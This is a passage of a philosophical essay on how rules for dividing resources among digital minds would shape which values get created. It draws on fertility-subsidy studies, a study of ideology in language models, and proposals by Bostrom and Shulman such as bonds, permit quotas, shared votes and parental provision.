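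They also found that some groups responded more than others. The response was greatest among middle-income families, and women with some post-secondary education responded more than women without it. So Quebec offered the money to every family, but the additional children came disproportionately from certain kinds of family. If those parents' beliefs differed on average from other parents' beliefs, the payment made some beliefs slightly more common in the next generation, although nobody designed it to. (That last step is an inference, since Malak and colleagues compared income and education, not beliefs.)

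A child subsidy lowers the price of having another child and makes families that already have children richer. Cohen, Dehejia and Romanov (2013), in *Financial Incentives and Fertility*, separated these effects using data on more than 300,000 Israeli women from 1999 to 2005, when the state's child subsidy changed. They found that the price had a clear effect on births, while income had a small effect that was negative for poorer families and positive for richer ones.

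The price effect matters most for digital minds. Giving every new mind an equal share lowers the price of making one, and on the invented island it lowers the price below zero, because a mind's share is worth more than the mind costs to make. By contrast, the C$8,000 offered to parents in Quebec was far less than the cost of raising a child. Most parents also want children for their own sake and stop at a few, while a company can keep making minds as long as it profits. Designers would therefore probably respond more strongly than parents do, but the studies of parents can't show by how much.

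### A smaller allowance and a more religious childhood

Payments can also change people's values without changing who is born. The clearest example is the surprising effect of an Israeli reform that Gershoni and colleagues studied.

Until 2003, Israeli mothers received a monthly allowance that rose steeply with each further child. The payment for a third child was almost double that for a second, and the payment for a fourth almost double that for a third. A reform then set a flat rate for every child born after 1 June 2003. The government revealed the details only at the end of April, so parents could not plan around the date. In 2004, a mother of four received 616 shekels a month if her youngest was born in June 2003, compared with 1,048 if the child was born in May.

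Gershoni and colleagues compared families whose fourth or later child was born shortly before the date with otherwise very similar families whose child was born shortly after. The later group lost an average of about $9,200 over more than ten years, roughly six months of full-time pay at the minimum wage. Both groups received the same payments for any children born after 2003, so they differed in income but not in the price of another child.

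Arab families responded much as economists would predict. Fathers eventually worked more, and couples had on average 0.109 fewer children after the reform. That is about 12 per cent fewer further children than they would otherwise have had, though only 1.8 per cent of an average family of 6.1 children.

Jewish families did not have fewer children or work more. Instead, some sent their children to ultra-Orthodox schools. Ultra-Orthodox Jews strictly follow religious law and reject modern values, and their schools concentrate on religious studies at the expense of secular subjects. But these schools offer a longer day, free lunches and subsidised after-school care, and many recruit pupils from outside the community. Among children aged five to twelve at the time of the reform, the chance of ever attending such a primary school rose by 2.7 percentage points, and among boys it rose by 4.9 points.

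The effects on the boys lasted, leaving them 3.7 percentage points less likely to earn the diploma that universities require, and about 4 points more likely to have married by twenty and to have had a child before twenty-two. Gershoni and colleagues interpret the early marriages and births as signs of a more religious way of life.

The state had cut a payment to all its citizens on the same terms, and some boys grew up more religious as a result. The allowance didn't reward religion. The cut left families short of something they needed, and a religious community was there to provide it. The same thing could happen to digital minds if their shares didn't cover the cost of running them. A company or a church might offer to keep them running on condition that they adopted its values. (Nobody has studied this, and the parallel is an inference.)

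The effect was modest, however. Roughly two-thirds of the children in the comparison group went to ultra-Orthodox schools anyway. Attendance at other religious schools fell at the same time, which suggests that the boys who switched came from religious or traditional homes. Gershoni and colleagues think the parents were compromising and had not changed their preferences, since they moved their school-age boys but mostly left girls and younger children where they were. The study is a discussion paper, so its results are provisional.

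If this account of the compromise is right, the parents who responded to the incentive kept their own values, but their sons' lives changed. Similarly, designers can respond to a rule by changing the convictions of the minds they make while keeping their own.

### Births, retention and the size of a faith

About 6 per cent of Israelis could be classed as ultra-Orthodox in 2003, and 13 per cent in 2022, according to survey figures that Gershoni and colleagues quote from the national statistics office. That rise implies that the ultra-Orthodox population grew roughly 4 to 5 per cent a year faster than the rest. The figures don't separate births from people joining or leaving, but large families clearly contributed. Manski and Mayshar, in *Private and Social Incentives for Fertility*, report that the number of children per woman rose from about three to about six over half a century among ultra-Orthodox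 Jews who were born in Israel or whose families came from Europe.

Over the same half-century, births fell sharply among Mizrahi Jews, whose families came from the Middle East and North Africa, and among Arabs other than the Bedouin. For most of that time, one national child allowance covered all these groups, although households with veteran status received a larger one from 1975 to 1993. Births rose in one community and fell in others under the same scheme, so it can't explain the difference by itself. Manski and Mayshar examine how private incentives may have combined with social ones, such as what a community expects of its members. An allocation rule for digital minds would presumably also affect some groups of designers differently from others.

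Births add to a faith only if the children stay in it. Suppose, for illustration, that women in a small community have six children each and a fraction *r* of them stay. Since half the children are girls, each generation is 3*r* times as large as the last, ignoring converts and early deaths. The community shrinks if fewer than a third of its children stay. If women in the surrounding population have three children each, that population grows by half in every generation, and the community's share of the total population rises only if more than half of its children stay. If nine in ten stay, the community grows 2.7-fold in a generation.

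Religious parents work hard to keep *r* high, using schools, early marriage and neighbourhoods where everybody shares the faith. The cathedral builder doesn't need these methods, because the minds he makes are certain to keep his aim. He also doesn't have to wait a generation for them.

A growing community can also defend the rule it lives under. The steep Israeli allowance was a central demand of the ultra-Orthodox parties, and the government that flattened it did not include them. This shows that the people who gain most from a rule may organise to keep it, though it doesn't prove that the allowance caused the community's growth. Similarly, if equal shares led a designer to make a million minds, and those minds had votes, they would have a strong interest in preserving equal shares.

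### What current AI models show

No current AI system receives a share of resources under an allocation rule, so the steering effect on digital minds remains a prediction. Researchers can, however, check whether a maker's outlook shows up in what it makes. If it did not, designers would have little reason to care about allocation rules.

In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) tested nineteen models from seventeen organisations in eight countries. Earlier researchers had mostly given models political questionnaires, but a model's answers can change with the wording of a question or the order of the options. Models also often avoid political questions, and counting avoidance as an opinion leads to false findings of bias.

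Buyl and colleagues asked each model to describe 3,991 political figures in each of the United Nations' six official languages that the model supported. They then showed each description to the same model in a new conversation and asked what its writer probably thought of the person, on a scale from very negative to very positive. For example, Claude, made by the American company Anthropic, rated its own description of Edward Snowden, who leaked documents on American surveillance, as neutral. To compare the models, they labelled the figures using 61 tags, such as support for the European Union or for free markets, and averaged each model's ratings for each tag.

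The models differed by region, roughly as one might expect. Western models rated figures associated with equality, minority groups and human rights relatively highly, and the two models built mainly for Arabic speakers were at the opposite end of the scale. When Buyl and colleagues compared Chinese models answering in Chinese with American models answering in English, the American models were more favourable to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists, while the Chinese models were more favourable to Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. The American models also differed from one another on progressive values. *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators* (Dolan, 2026) reports that *npj Artificial Intelligence* has since published the findings.

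The language of the question also mattered. The same model could take a different stance in Russian than in English, which makes it harder to trace the stance to the company's own views. Models learn from text, and text in Russian or Arabic reflects its writers' opinions, so a developer could produce a model with a regional outlook without intending to. Buyl and colleagues write that design choices may instil views "intentionally or inadvertently".

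Teuken, a small German model, is the study's closest example of developers deliberately choosing a model's values. They built it to reflect European values better than English-centred models do. Its answers in French and Spanish were clear progressive outliers. This fits the idea that developers can give a model the values they intend, but it is one model, and nobody tested a version built without that aim.

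The models from China also fell into two groups, one focused on the domestic market and the other on international users. Commercial incentives may explain the split. A company that builds for customers abroad has a reason to avoid views that would put them off, just as the boat merchant on the island has a reason to make minds that want boats. But Buyl and colleagues did not test the cause, and the companies may have trained on different texts.

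Their method has other limits. Each model judged its own descriptions, so a model that tends to rate mild remarks as critical would seem to have harsher opinions. Buyl and colleagues also subtracted the average rating for each tag before comparing regions, so those comparisons would miss any opinion that every model shared. More than half of the variation (54.7 per cent) fell along a single line from progressive pluralism to conservative nationalism, which suggests that the models disagree mainly in one way but doesn't show how alike they are overall. To find out how far the same few models are making everyone's information more uniform, a study would have to measure what the models have in common and how many people use each one.

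The models in the study also date from 2024, and the companies have largely replaced them with newer ones. Describing a politician favourably is very different from having a conception of the good, and it doesn't show what a system would do with an income or whether it would want one.

Buyl and colleagues decline to say which models are biased and which are neutral. They cite the political theorist Chantal Mouffe, who thinks democracies should let rival outlooks compete openly and not aim for a neutral position above them. For models, this would mean many developers with different outlooks and no single unbiased system. It would not settle whether the winning outlooks are the ones people find most convincing or only the ones whose makers can afford the most copies, a question that matters under an allocation rule.

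### Would the minds that multiply win?

Values might also spread among digital minds without anybody choosing them, because some minds leave more copies than others. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, warn that if nobody regulates this process, whatever reproduces fastest in the very short run will override the values of existing governments and electorates.

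Equal shares could speed this up. Suppose 100 minds divide 1,000 units equally every year, a new mind costs 2 units to make, and running a mind costs nothing. Ninety-nine minds spend their shares on boats, and one spends everything on copying itself. In the first year it makes five copies with its 10 units. All six then receive shares and spend them on more copies. After four years there are about 476 copiers, 83 per cent of the population, and a boat-lover's share has fallen from 10 units to less than 2. This happens even though no designer planned it and the rule treats every mind alike.

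If new minds had to earn a living, willing workers would spread. Bostrom and Shulman describe an unusually compliant digital mind that copies itself into an enormous exploited underclass because employers want compliant workers. Shulman and Bostrom also expect economic pressure to frequently erase "obsolete" minds and replace them with ones that earn more on the same hardware. Minds selected this way needn't want to multiply. Dairy cattle became numerous because people found them useful, while their wild ancestors went extinct.

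Digital minds could also spread by conquest. Bostrom and Shulman point out that an invader who massacres a human population destroys the country's production, while one who hacks or replaces a population of digital minds and leaves the computers intact can take over that production. The allocation rule would then hardly matter, since the invader would presumably replace it along with the minds.

Humans provide some evidence of what selection does to minds. Shulman and Bostrom observe that evolution shaped our pleasures and pains to encourage behaviour that led to more descendants, not to make our lives go well. Boredom and tolerance reduce our enjoyment even when nothing has gone wrong. So a long process of selection can produce desires that no designer chose and that don't particularly benefit the minds that have them.

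Selection may not determine what digital minds value, because selection needs variation and software can be copied exactly. A designer who locks a mind's values could run a billion copies without any of them developing a stronger desire to copy itself. Different designs would still compete, so locking values limits selection only if few designs exist or all designers show similar restraint.

Recent human history also suggests that ideas can change faster than selection can act. Births have fallen in most of the world over the past fifty years, and hundreds of millions of people have come to want smaller families even though selection favors wanting large ones. But fifty years is only about two human generations, and in the island example the copiers took over in four rounds of copying. If digital minds could copy themselves in hours, selection might act faster than ideas change.

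Minds that value copying for its own sake may not come to dominate, because almost any goal can give a threatened mind a reason to multiply. The ninety-nine boat-lovers could see what the copier was doing and use their own shares to make copies for as long as it did. After four years there would be 2,100 minds, each with a share of less than half a unit, but 99 per cent of them would still love boats. If every group of minds responded this way, competition would change how they behaved but leave their final aims in much the same proportions as before.

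The boat-lovers could do this only by giving up boats for four years, and some would refuse. Minds that want a boat now would lose ground to minds that want a great many boats later. The cathedral builder's minds would do well, since a cathedral can wait. Human beings need food and shelter every day and can't put their whole income into copies of themselves, so they would do badly. Even if selection didn't favour any particular creed, it could still favour patient aims over urgent ones, and some conceptions of the good allow more patience than others. Someone who thinks a good life means looking after the people around her can't put that off until she has outbred her competitors.

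## Rules on creating minds that do not rank values

The cathedral builder and the self-copying minds both gain because each new mind reduces other people's shares. A society could address this by regulating who may create minds and who pays for them, without considering what the minds will want. Bostrom and Shulman write that once people can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, a society has to either modify one person, one vote or regulate the production of such minds.

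Limits on births would normally violate reproductive liberty. Shulman and Bostrom reply by asking whether people would accept the same rule for humans who could reproduce as digital minds can. They think people would, and they mention a bond that parents post before creating a child, permits allocated by quota, and a vote that a creator shares with his copies. Officials could apply any of these rules without judging which values are better, but the rules differ in how much of the steering effect they remove.

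### Posting a bond

Under the first proposal, prospective parents would have to deposit enough to meet their offspring's needs. Suppose a digital mind needs 5 units to run for its whole life. As before, ten islanders hold 100 units each, a mind costs 2 units to make, and everyone gets an equal share. The builder deposits 50 units and makes ten minds. Each mind receives a share of 50 units, ten times what it needs, so the builder gets his whole deposit back. The cathedral gets 530 units, the same as it would have without the deposit.

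The bond limits how many minds he can make. With 100 units to deposit, he can make only twenty, which gives the cathedral 660 units. Without a bond, he could have made 57 and got 752. If somebody lends him the deposit, this limit disappears. But the bond covers only what a mind needs, while the nine other islanders lose what the mind is entitled to, which is much more.

The bond is neutral in aim because its size depends on a mind's needs, not its goals. But a mind that runs on little hardware requires a smaller deposit than one with a body, so people without much money would make the first kind. Officials would also have to decide what counts as a need. If they decided that sociable minds need companions, those minds would become more expensive to make.

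A bond also protects a mind whose maker switches it on and then loses interest. Bostrom and Shulman want regulation to prevent lives that aren't adequately good, and point out that firms and states may create minds without any parental sympathy for them.

### Permits by quota

Suppose instead that each of the ten islanders gets one permit to make one mind. If they all use their permits, there are twenty claimants with 50 units each, and each islander and her mind together have 98 units after subtracting the 2 used to make the mind. In the unlimited race, each side ended up with 12. The quota prevents nearly all the waste, but islanders still have an incentive to make minds. An islander who leaves her permit unused while the others use theirs gets one of nineteen shares, about 53 units, so she is under pressure to make a mind that shares her aims even if she doesn't want one.

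Letting people sell their permits could make things worse. Suppose the nine want only private boats, so a new mind would be no use to them. Each might sell her permit for any price that covers her own loss from one more claimant. That loss is under 8 units at first and falls with every sale, so the builder could buy all nine permits for about 41 units and still have 489 for his cathedral. No seller would take into account the loss her sale caused the other eight. If the nine had shared projects of their own, each permit would be worth 48 units to its owner, because using it takes 2 units and brings in a share of 50. A builder who bought nine at that price would have 98 left, no more than if he had used only his own. Tradable permits are neutral in aim, but they favour people with a collective project who live among people with private ones.

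A quota on creating minds also requires a decision about whether the new minds get permits. If they do, the population can double in every round, and the quota soon limits very little. If they don't, they lack a freedom that everyone else has. *Universal procreation rights and future generations*, which concerns human beings, notes that having children above the replacement rate is eventually unsustainable and suggests treating the opportunity to procreate as a finite resource that can be distributed more or less equally across generations.

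But software need not age, and if nobody dies, the replacement rate is zero. The first generation would use up the whole resource. The islanders could issue one permit per death, but most deaths would be human, and minds that never die would gradually fill the vacancies. The values of the earliest digital minds would have a permanent advantage, although nobody had preferred those values.

A quota also needs policing. Bostrom and Shulman think society will have to know what happens on any computer that can house digital minds, including private ones. They suggest that the inspector could itself be a digital mind, which would look at everything, report whether it had found a crime, and then discard its memories. They also say that copies made by illegal mass-replication might receive less political power, to reduce the incentive to make them. A similar rule that denied such copies a share of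 resources would deter the builder, but it would punish the minds for something the builder did.

### Dividing one vote

If the builder copies himself ten times and has to share his vote with the copies, each of the eleven has an eleventh of a vote. Together they still have one vote in ten, and a hundred copies would have no more. This removes the electoral incentive to make copies, and the rule can be applied without knowing how the copies vote.

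Shulman and Bostrom suggest dividing one vote among several minds only when the minds are exact duplicates. If a society made every maker share his vote equally with the minds he designed, a maker whose ten minds disagreed with him would give ten-elevenths of his vote to his opponents. People would then no longer make minds to win elections, but anyone who made them for another reason would have a motive to make them agree with him.

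The rule also treats later generations badly. If one of the builder's copies copies itself ten times, it and its copies each have 1/121 of a vote, and after a few more rounds of copying politicians could ignore most of the digital population. People might well accept this for a man who duplicated himself just before an election, but it is harder to accept for copies that have lived separate lives for a century. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that closely related instances of a mind might hold rights and responsibilities collectively, much as we hold a person responsible today for what she did last year. That seems right for copies made yesterday, but less so as they become more different.

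Eleven minds that share a vote can still claim eleven shares of resources. To prevent this, creators would have to share their resources as well.

### Endowing new minds from one's own share

Philosophers already disagree about whether parents or society should pay for children. Eric Rakowski, quoted in Elford's *Fairness, Costs, and Procreative Justice* (2023), writes that "babies are not brought by storks whose whims are beyond our control". Particular people are responsible for a child's existence, so Rakowski asks what right they have to make everyone else settle for less than a fair share. *Equality of resources and procreative justice* (Casal and Williams 2004), which Elford also quotes, reaches a similar conclusion from Dworkin's theory, that resources for new children should ideally come only from their parents' share.

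Serena Olsaretti, a critic of this view, calls it Parental Provision, a name she takes from Casal and Williams. In *Egalitarian Justice, Population Size and Parents' Responsibility for the Costs of Children*, she illustrates it with two people who have 30 units each, one of whom has a child. If everyone shares the cost, all three have 20 units, and a grandchild reduces each share to 15. Under Parental Provision, the childless person always has 30, while the parent gives all 30 of his units to his child, who later does the same for the grandchild.

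Hillel Steiner and Peter Vallentyne, whom Olsaretti quotes, defend the view by imagining that the parent had used up 20 of his units on something else. He couldn't then demand an equal division of the remaining 40, because his right was only to start with an equal share. They think he has no stronger claim if he creates a person instead.

On the cathedral island, the other nine now keep 100 units each. The builder spends 20 units making his ten minds, so he and they share the remaining 80, or about 7 each. The cathedral gets those 80 units, compared with 100 if he had made no minds. It would get 98 with one mind, 60 with twenty and nothing with fifty. The race between islanders also ends, because anyone who stays out of it keeps 100 units whatever the others do.

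Requiring people to fund the minds they create from their own budgets also makes prices harder to manipulate. Under equal shares, adding ten compute-loving minds cuts the mathematician's compute from about 31 units to 6. If one islander had to fund those minds from his own budget, the mathematician would still have about 24 units, ignoring the cost of making the minds.

The rule is neutral in aim because it charges the same for a mind that loves cathedrals as for one that loves boats, and its defenders rely on this neutrality. Olsaretti explains that they think a liberal state can't exempt parents from the cost of their choices on the ground that parenting is especially valuable, since reasonable people disagree about that. Someone whose religion tells him to fill the world with minds will find it expensive to follow, just as Louis finds wine expensive.

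Elford doubts that equality by itself supports making parents pay. He separates two reasons for holding people responsible for their choices. One is fairness, which makes it acceptable for someone to be worse off than others if that results from her own choice. The other is that people have claims against others imposing certain costs on them. The cathedral case shows why the difference matters, though Elford doesn't discuss anything like it. When ten minds join under equal shares, everybody has 50 units, so the nine can't complain that they have less than others. To object, they need a claim against this particular cost.

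People often make others worse off without owing them anything, for example by moving to a town and pushing up the rents. A defender has to say why the builder is different, and the obvious answer is that he arranged the loss to profit from it. That answer supports charging designers better than it supports charging parents. But it would justify charging only the designers who profit, and since officials can't easily tell which ones do, they would probably have to charge them all.

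### What a rich creator can still buy

If creators must provide for new minds from their own resources, they no longer have a reason to make minds to obtain other people's resources. They can still use their own resources as they could before. For example, a shipowner who has fairly earned 1,000 units can make ten minds that love ships and leave each with about 89 units, while a neighbour with 100 units who made ten would leave each with about 7.

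Spending on ships falls from 1,000 units to 980. But there are now eleven ship-lovers instead of one, which matters in elections unless they share a vote, and probably affects what people come to regard as normal. The minds may also outlive her. A rich woman's heirs usually have other interests, but minds with her values and money could keep a shipyard going for five hundred years.

Conceptions of the good that prize making minds also gain an advantage. Olsaretti notes that Parental Provision is compatible with substantial population growth, and quotes Bruce Ackerman's example of a million people on a spaceship. They may have two million children if they invest well enough to have two million grains of manna (his imaginary resource) when the children come of age. If each digital mind could earn enough in a year to make and endow one more like itself, a group that thought this worth doing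 would grow a thousandfold in ten years. It would come to outnumber everyone else without taking anything from them.

Creators would also still have a reason to choose what their minds want. The cathedral gets 80 units if the builder makes ten minds that love cathedrals, but only his own 7 if they love boats.

A fairer version of the charge would influence designers' choice of values in yet another way. According to Olsaretti, defenders of Parental Provision can reasonably object only to the net cost of a child, after subtracting the benefits it brings to others. If a digital mind had a claim to 100 units and added 60 to the common stock, its maker would owe 40. Makers would then owe little for minds that enjoyed paid work, but the full 100 for a mind that wanted to spend its life in contemplation.

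### The poor creator's minds

The most serious objection is that the division is unfair to the minds. On the island, the ten cathedral minds have about 7 units each, and their neighbours have 100. The cathedral minds would prefer their neighbours' bundles, so the division fails the envy test. They are poor because of who made them, which in Dworkin's terms is a circumstance and not an ambition. A mind that the shipowner made has twelve times as much, also because of who made it.

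One reply is that these minds have lives worth living and wouldn't otherwise exist. In *Equality and the Duties of Procreators*, Vallentyne (2002) argues that the only special duty procreators owe their offspring is to ensure that they have the prospect of a life worth living, and 7 units might be enough for that. But he also thinks procreators owe it to other people not to let their offspring adversely affect those people's equality rights and duties. In the passage Elford quotes, Vallentyne asks who should bear the cost of satisfying a child's equality rights, which assumes that the child has them. If digital minds have them too, the builder's minds can still claim a full share, and he wrongs his neighbours if they have to provide it.

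A simpler rule would forbid anyone to make a mind without providing a full share for it. Nobody on the island could then make one, because it would take 102 units. Olsaretti says that Parental Provision would ideally bind people not to have children in conditions of this kind. She finds a precedent in John Stuart Mill, who thought the state could legitimately forbid couples to marry unless they could show they had the means to support a family.

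Requiring a bond before people have children seems harsh because it denies poor people one of the most important things in most lives. Being unable to create a digital mind that loves cathedrals is usually a smaller loss, though some people will care about a digital mind as they would about a child. A company can also wait until it has the money before it switches a mind on, whereas pregnancies are often accidental. The bond is useful here if it equals a full share and the mind draws on it instead of the common stock.

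Some creators will break the rule or go bankrupt anyway. Olsaretti allows that a defender of Parental Provision can require everyone else to step in, since treating the childless unjustly is presumably a smaller injustice than neglecting the child. But if the islanders topped up the ten minds to an equal share, the cathedral would get 530 units again, and the builder would have a strong incentive to go bankrupt. They could instead guarantee each mind enough computer time to live on and forbid it to sell any. Even if that freed all 80 units for the cathedral, the builder would have done better by making no minds. The minds would survive but be poor, and one that would rather die than see its cathedral unfinished might resent being given computer time it couldn't sell to buy stone.

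Creators could also share the cost. Forbes (2026) argues from Dworkin's theory that parents should receive the hypothetical market price of renewing the population, and that sharing costs is appropriate only between parents. Suppose the builder makes ten minds, an islander called Ada makes one, and the two makers and their minds pool the makers' 200 units. Each of the thirteen gets about 15, so the minds are less poor, and the eight islanders who made nothing still have 100 each. But after the cost of making the minds, the builder's side has 149 units and Ada's has 29, so the builder again has an incentive to make minds, at Ada's expense.

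Olsaretti rejects Parental Provision altogether. Under it, each person ideally has a claim to a fair share only against her own parents, so citizens no longer owe one another anything as a matter of equality. This would be worse for a digital mind, because its only claim to a fair share would be against the person or company that already had the most power over it.

She also argues that people's fair shares come mostly from social cooperation, which continues only because somebody has children, so the childless can't claim the benefits of other people's children and refuse to share the costs. On the island, the 1,000 units exist with or without the new minds, so the nine can still complain. If digital minds did most of the work in an economy, humans would have a much weaker case that only the makers should pay for them.

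*What Do We Owe to Poor Families?* (2014) adds that parents may be fulfilling an obligation to procreate that their whole generation shares, even if their child leaves everyone else worse off. Shulman and Bostrom mention views on which failing to fill the future with flourishing digital minds would be a catastrophe. Someone who held such a view could say that the creators of these minds deserve a subsidy, but a state that paid it for this reason would be taking sides on whether making minds is good.

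### Rules that do look at values

Creators who pay would still choose their minds' values, so some people will want to regulate those values directly. One such rule would forbid making a mind devoted to its maker's ends. Officials would have to look at values to enforce it, but only to compare the mind's with its maker's. Someone devoted to building cathedrals could still make minds that love boats, and vice versa.

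A liberal can defend a ban on creating minds that spend their share as their maker wishes in the same way as a ban on buying votes. Somebody who buys a vote has two votes, and the state can forbid this without taking a view on how either person should vote. Similarly, if every mind gets an equal share of resources, somebody who makes a mind to spend its share as he wishes has, in effect, two shares. Even someone who wants to spend resources on cathedrals could support the ban, because it also stops people who prefer harbours from gaining extra shares this way.

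The builder could get around the ban by agreeing with a harbour enthusiast that each will make the minds the other wants. To stop the boat merchant, the ban would also have to cover any aim the mind's maker profits from, which for a company might be nearly every aim. People also generally give minds the values they think are good, so an honest programmer couldn't make an honest mind unless the law exempted honesty. That exemption is easy to justify, but others would be more controversial.

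A narrower ban, covering only servile minds, wouldn't need a list of exemptions or prevent anybody from choosing a life of obedience later.

One test of whether supporters of the broad ban really care about fair terms is whether they would still want it if creators had to provide their minds' resources themselves. The builder's cathedral-lovers would then take nothing from the nine, so the comparison with buying votes would no longer apply. Someone who still wanted the ban might be thinking of what creators owe to the minds they make, which a neutral liberal can accept as a reason. Or they might believe that serving another person's project is a poor way to live, which a neutral liberal can't accept as a reason.

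Another rule would require variety, for example by allowing no more than half of a maker's minds to share an aim. The builder could easily evade this by making ten minds that love cathedrals and ten that want only that at least fourteen stars exist, like a mind Shulman and Bostrom imagine. Each of the thirty claimants gets 33 units, and the star-lovers have no use for theirs. If they agree to give their units to the cathedral, it gets 660 units, the same as if all twenty minds had loved cathedrals. Officials could refuse to count trivial aims, but then they would be ranking aims.

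Regulators would also have to decide which aims are the same. If building cathedrals and building mosques count as one aim, religious makers can create fewer minds than if the two count separately, and no idea of fairness settles which is right. Copying competition authorities would not avoid a quota. Those authorities protect variety without judging anyone's products, but they do it by restricting the size of a bakery chain, not by limiting how many customers may like rye bread. The equivalent for digital minds is a cap on how many each maker may create, which is also a quota.

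Bostrom and Shulman propose a milder principle, that we should prefer to create minds whose preferences, taken together, don't strongly conflict with those of the existing population or of other new minds. They want to preserve at least the possibility of an arrangement that broadly satisfies everyone. A liberal can accept this where the conflict is over scarce goods, because a million minds that all want the same marble make it harder to give anybody a decent share. But preferences also conflict when a mind thinks the existing population is doing something wrong, so in a slave-owning society the principle would have counted against creating abolitionists.

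She has a stronger case for regulating minds that would sacrifice themselves for a group's goal. Bostrom and Shulman point out that legal penalties assume that personal punishment deters people, but it wouldn't deter these minds. They suggest that the law might have to target the group's goals or the minds' creators instead. Targeting creators is easier to reconcile with neutrality. The state would still be acting on the minds' disposition, but its reason would be the same whether they served a charity or a criminal gang, because no division of resources is secure against minds that no penalty can deter.
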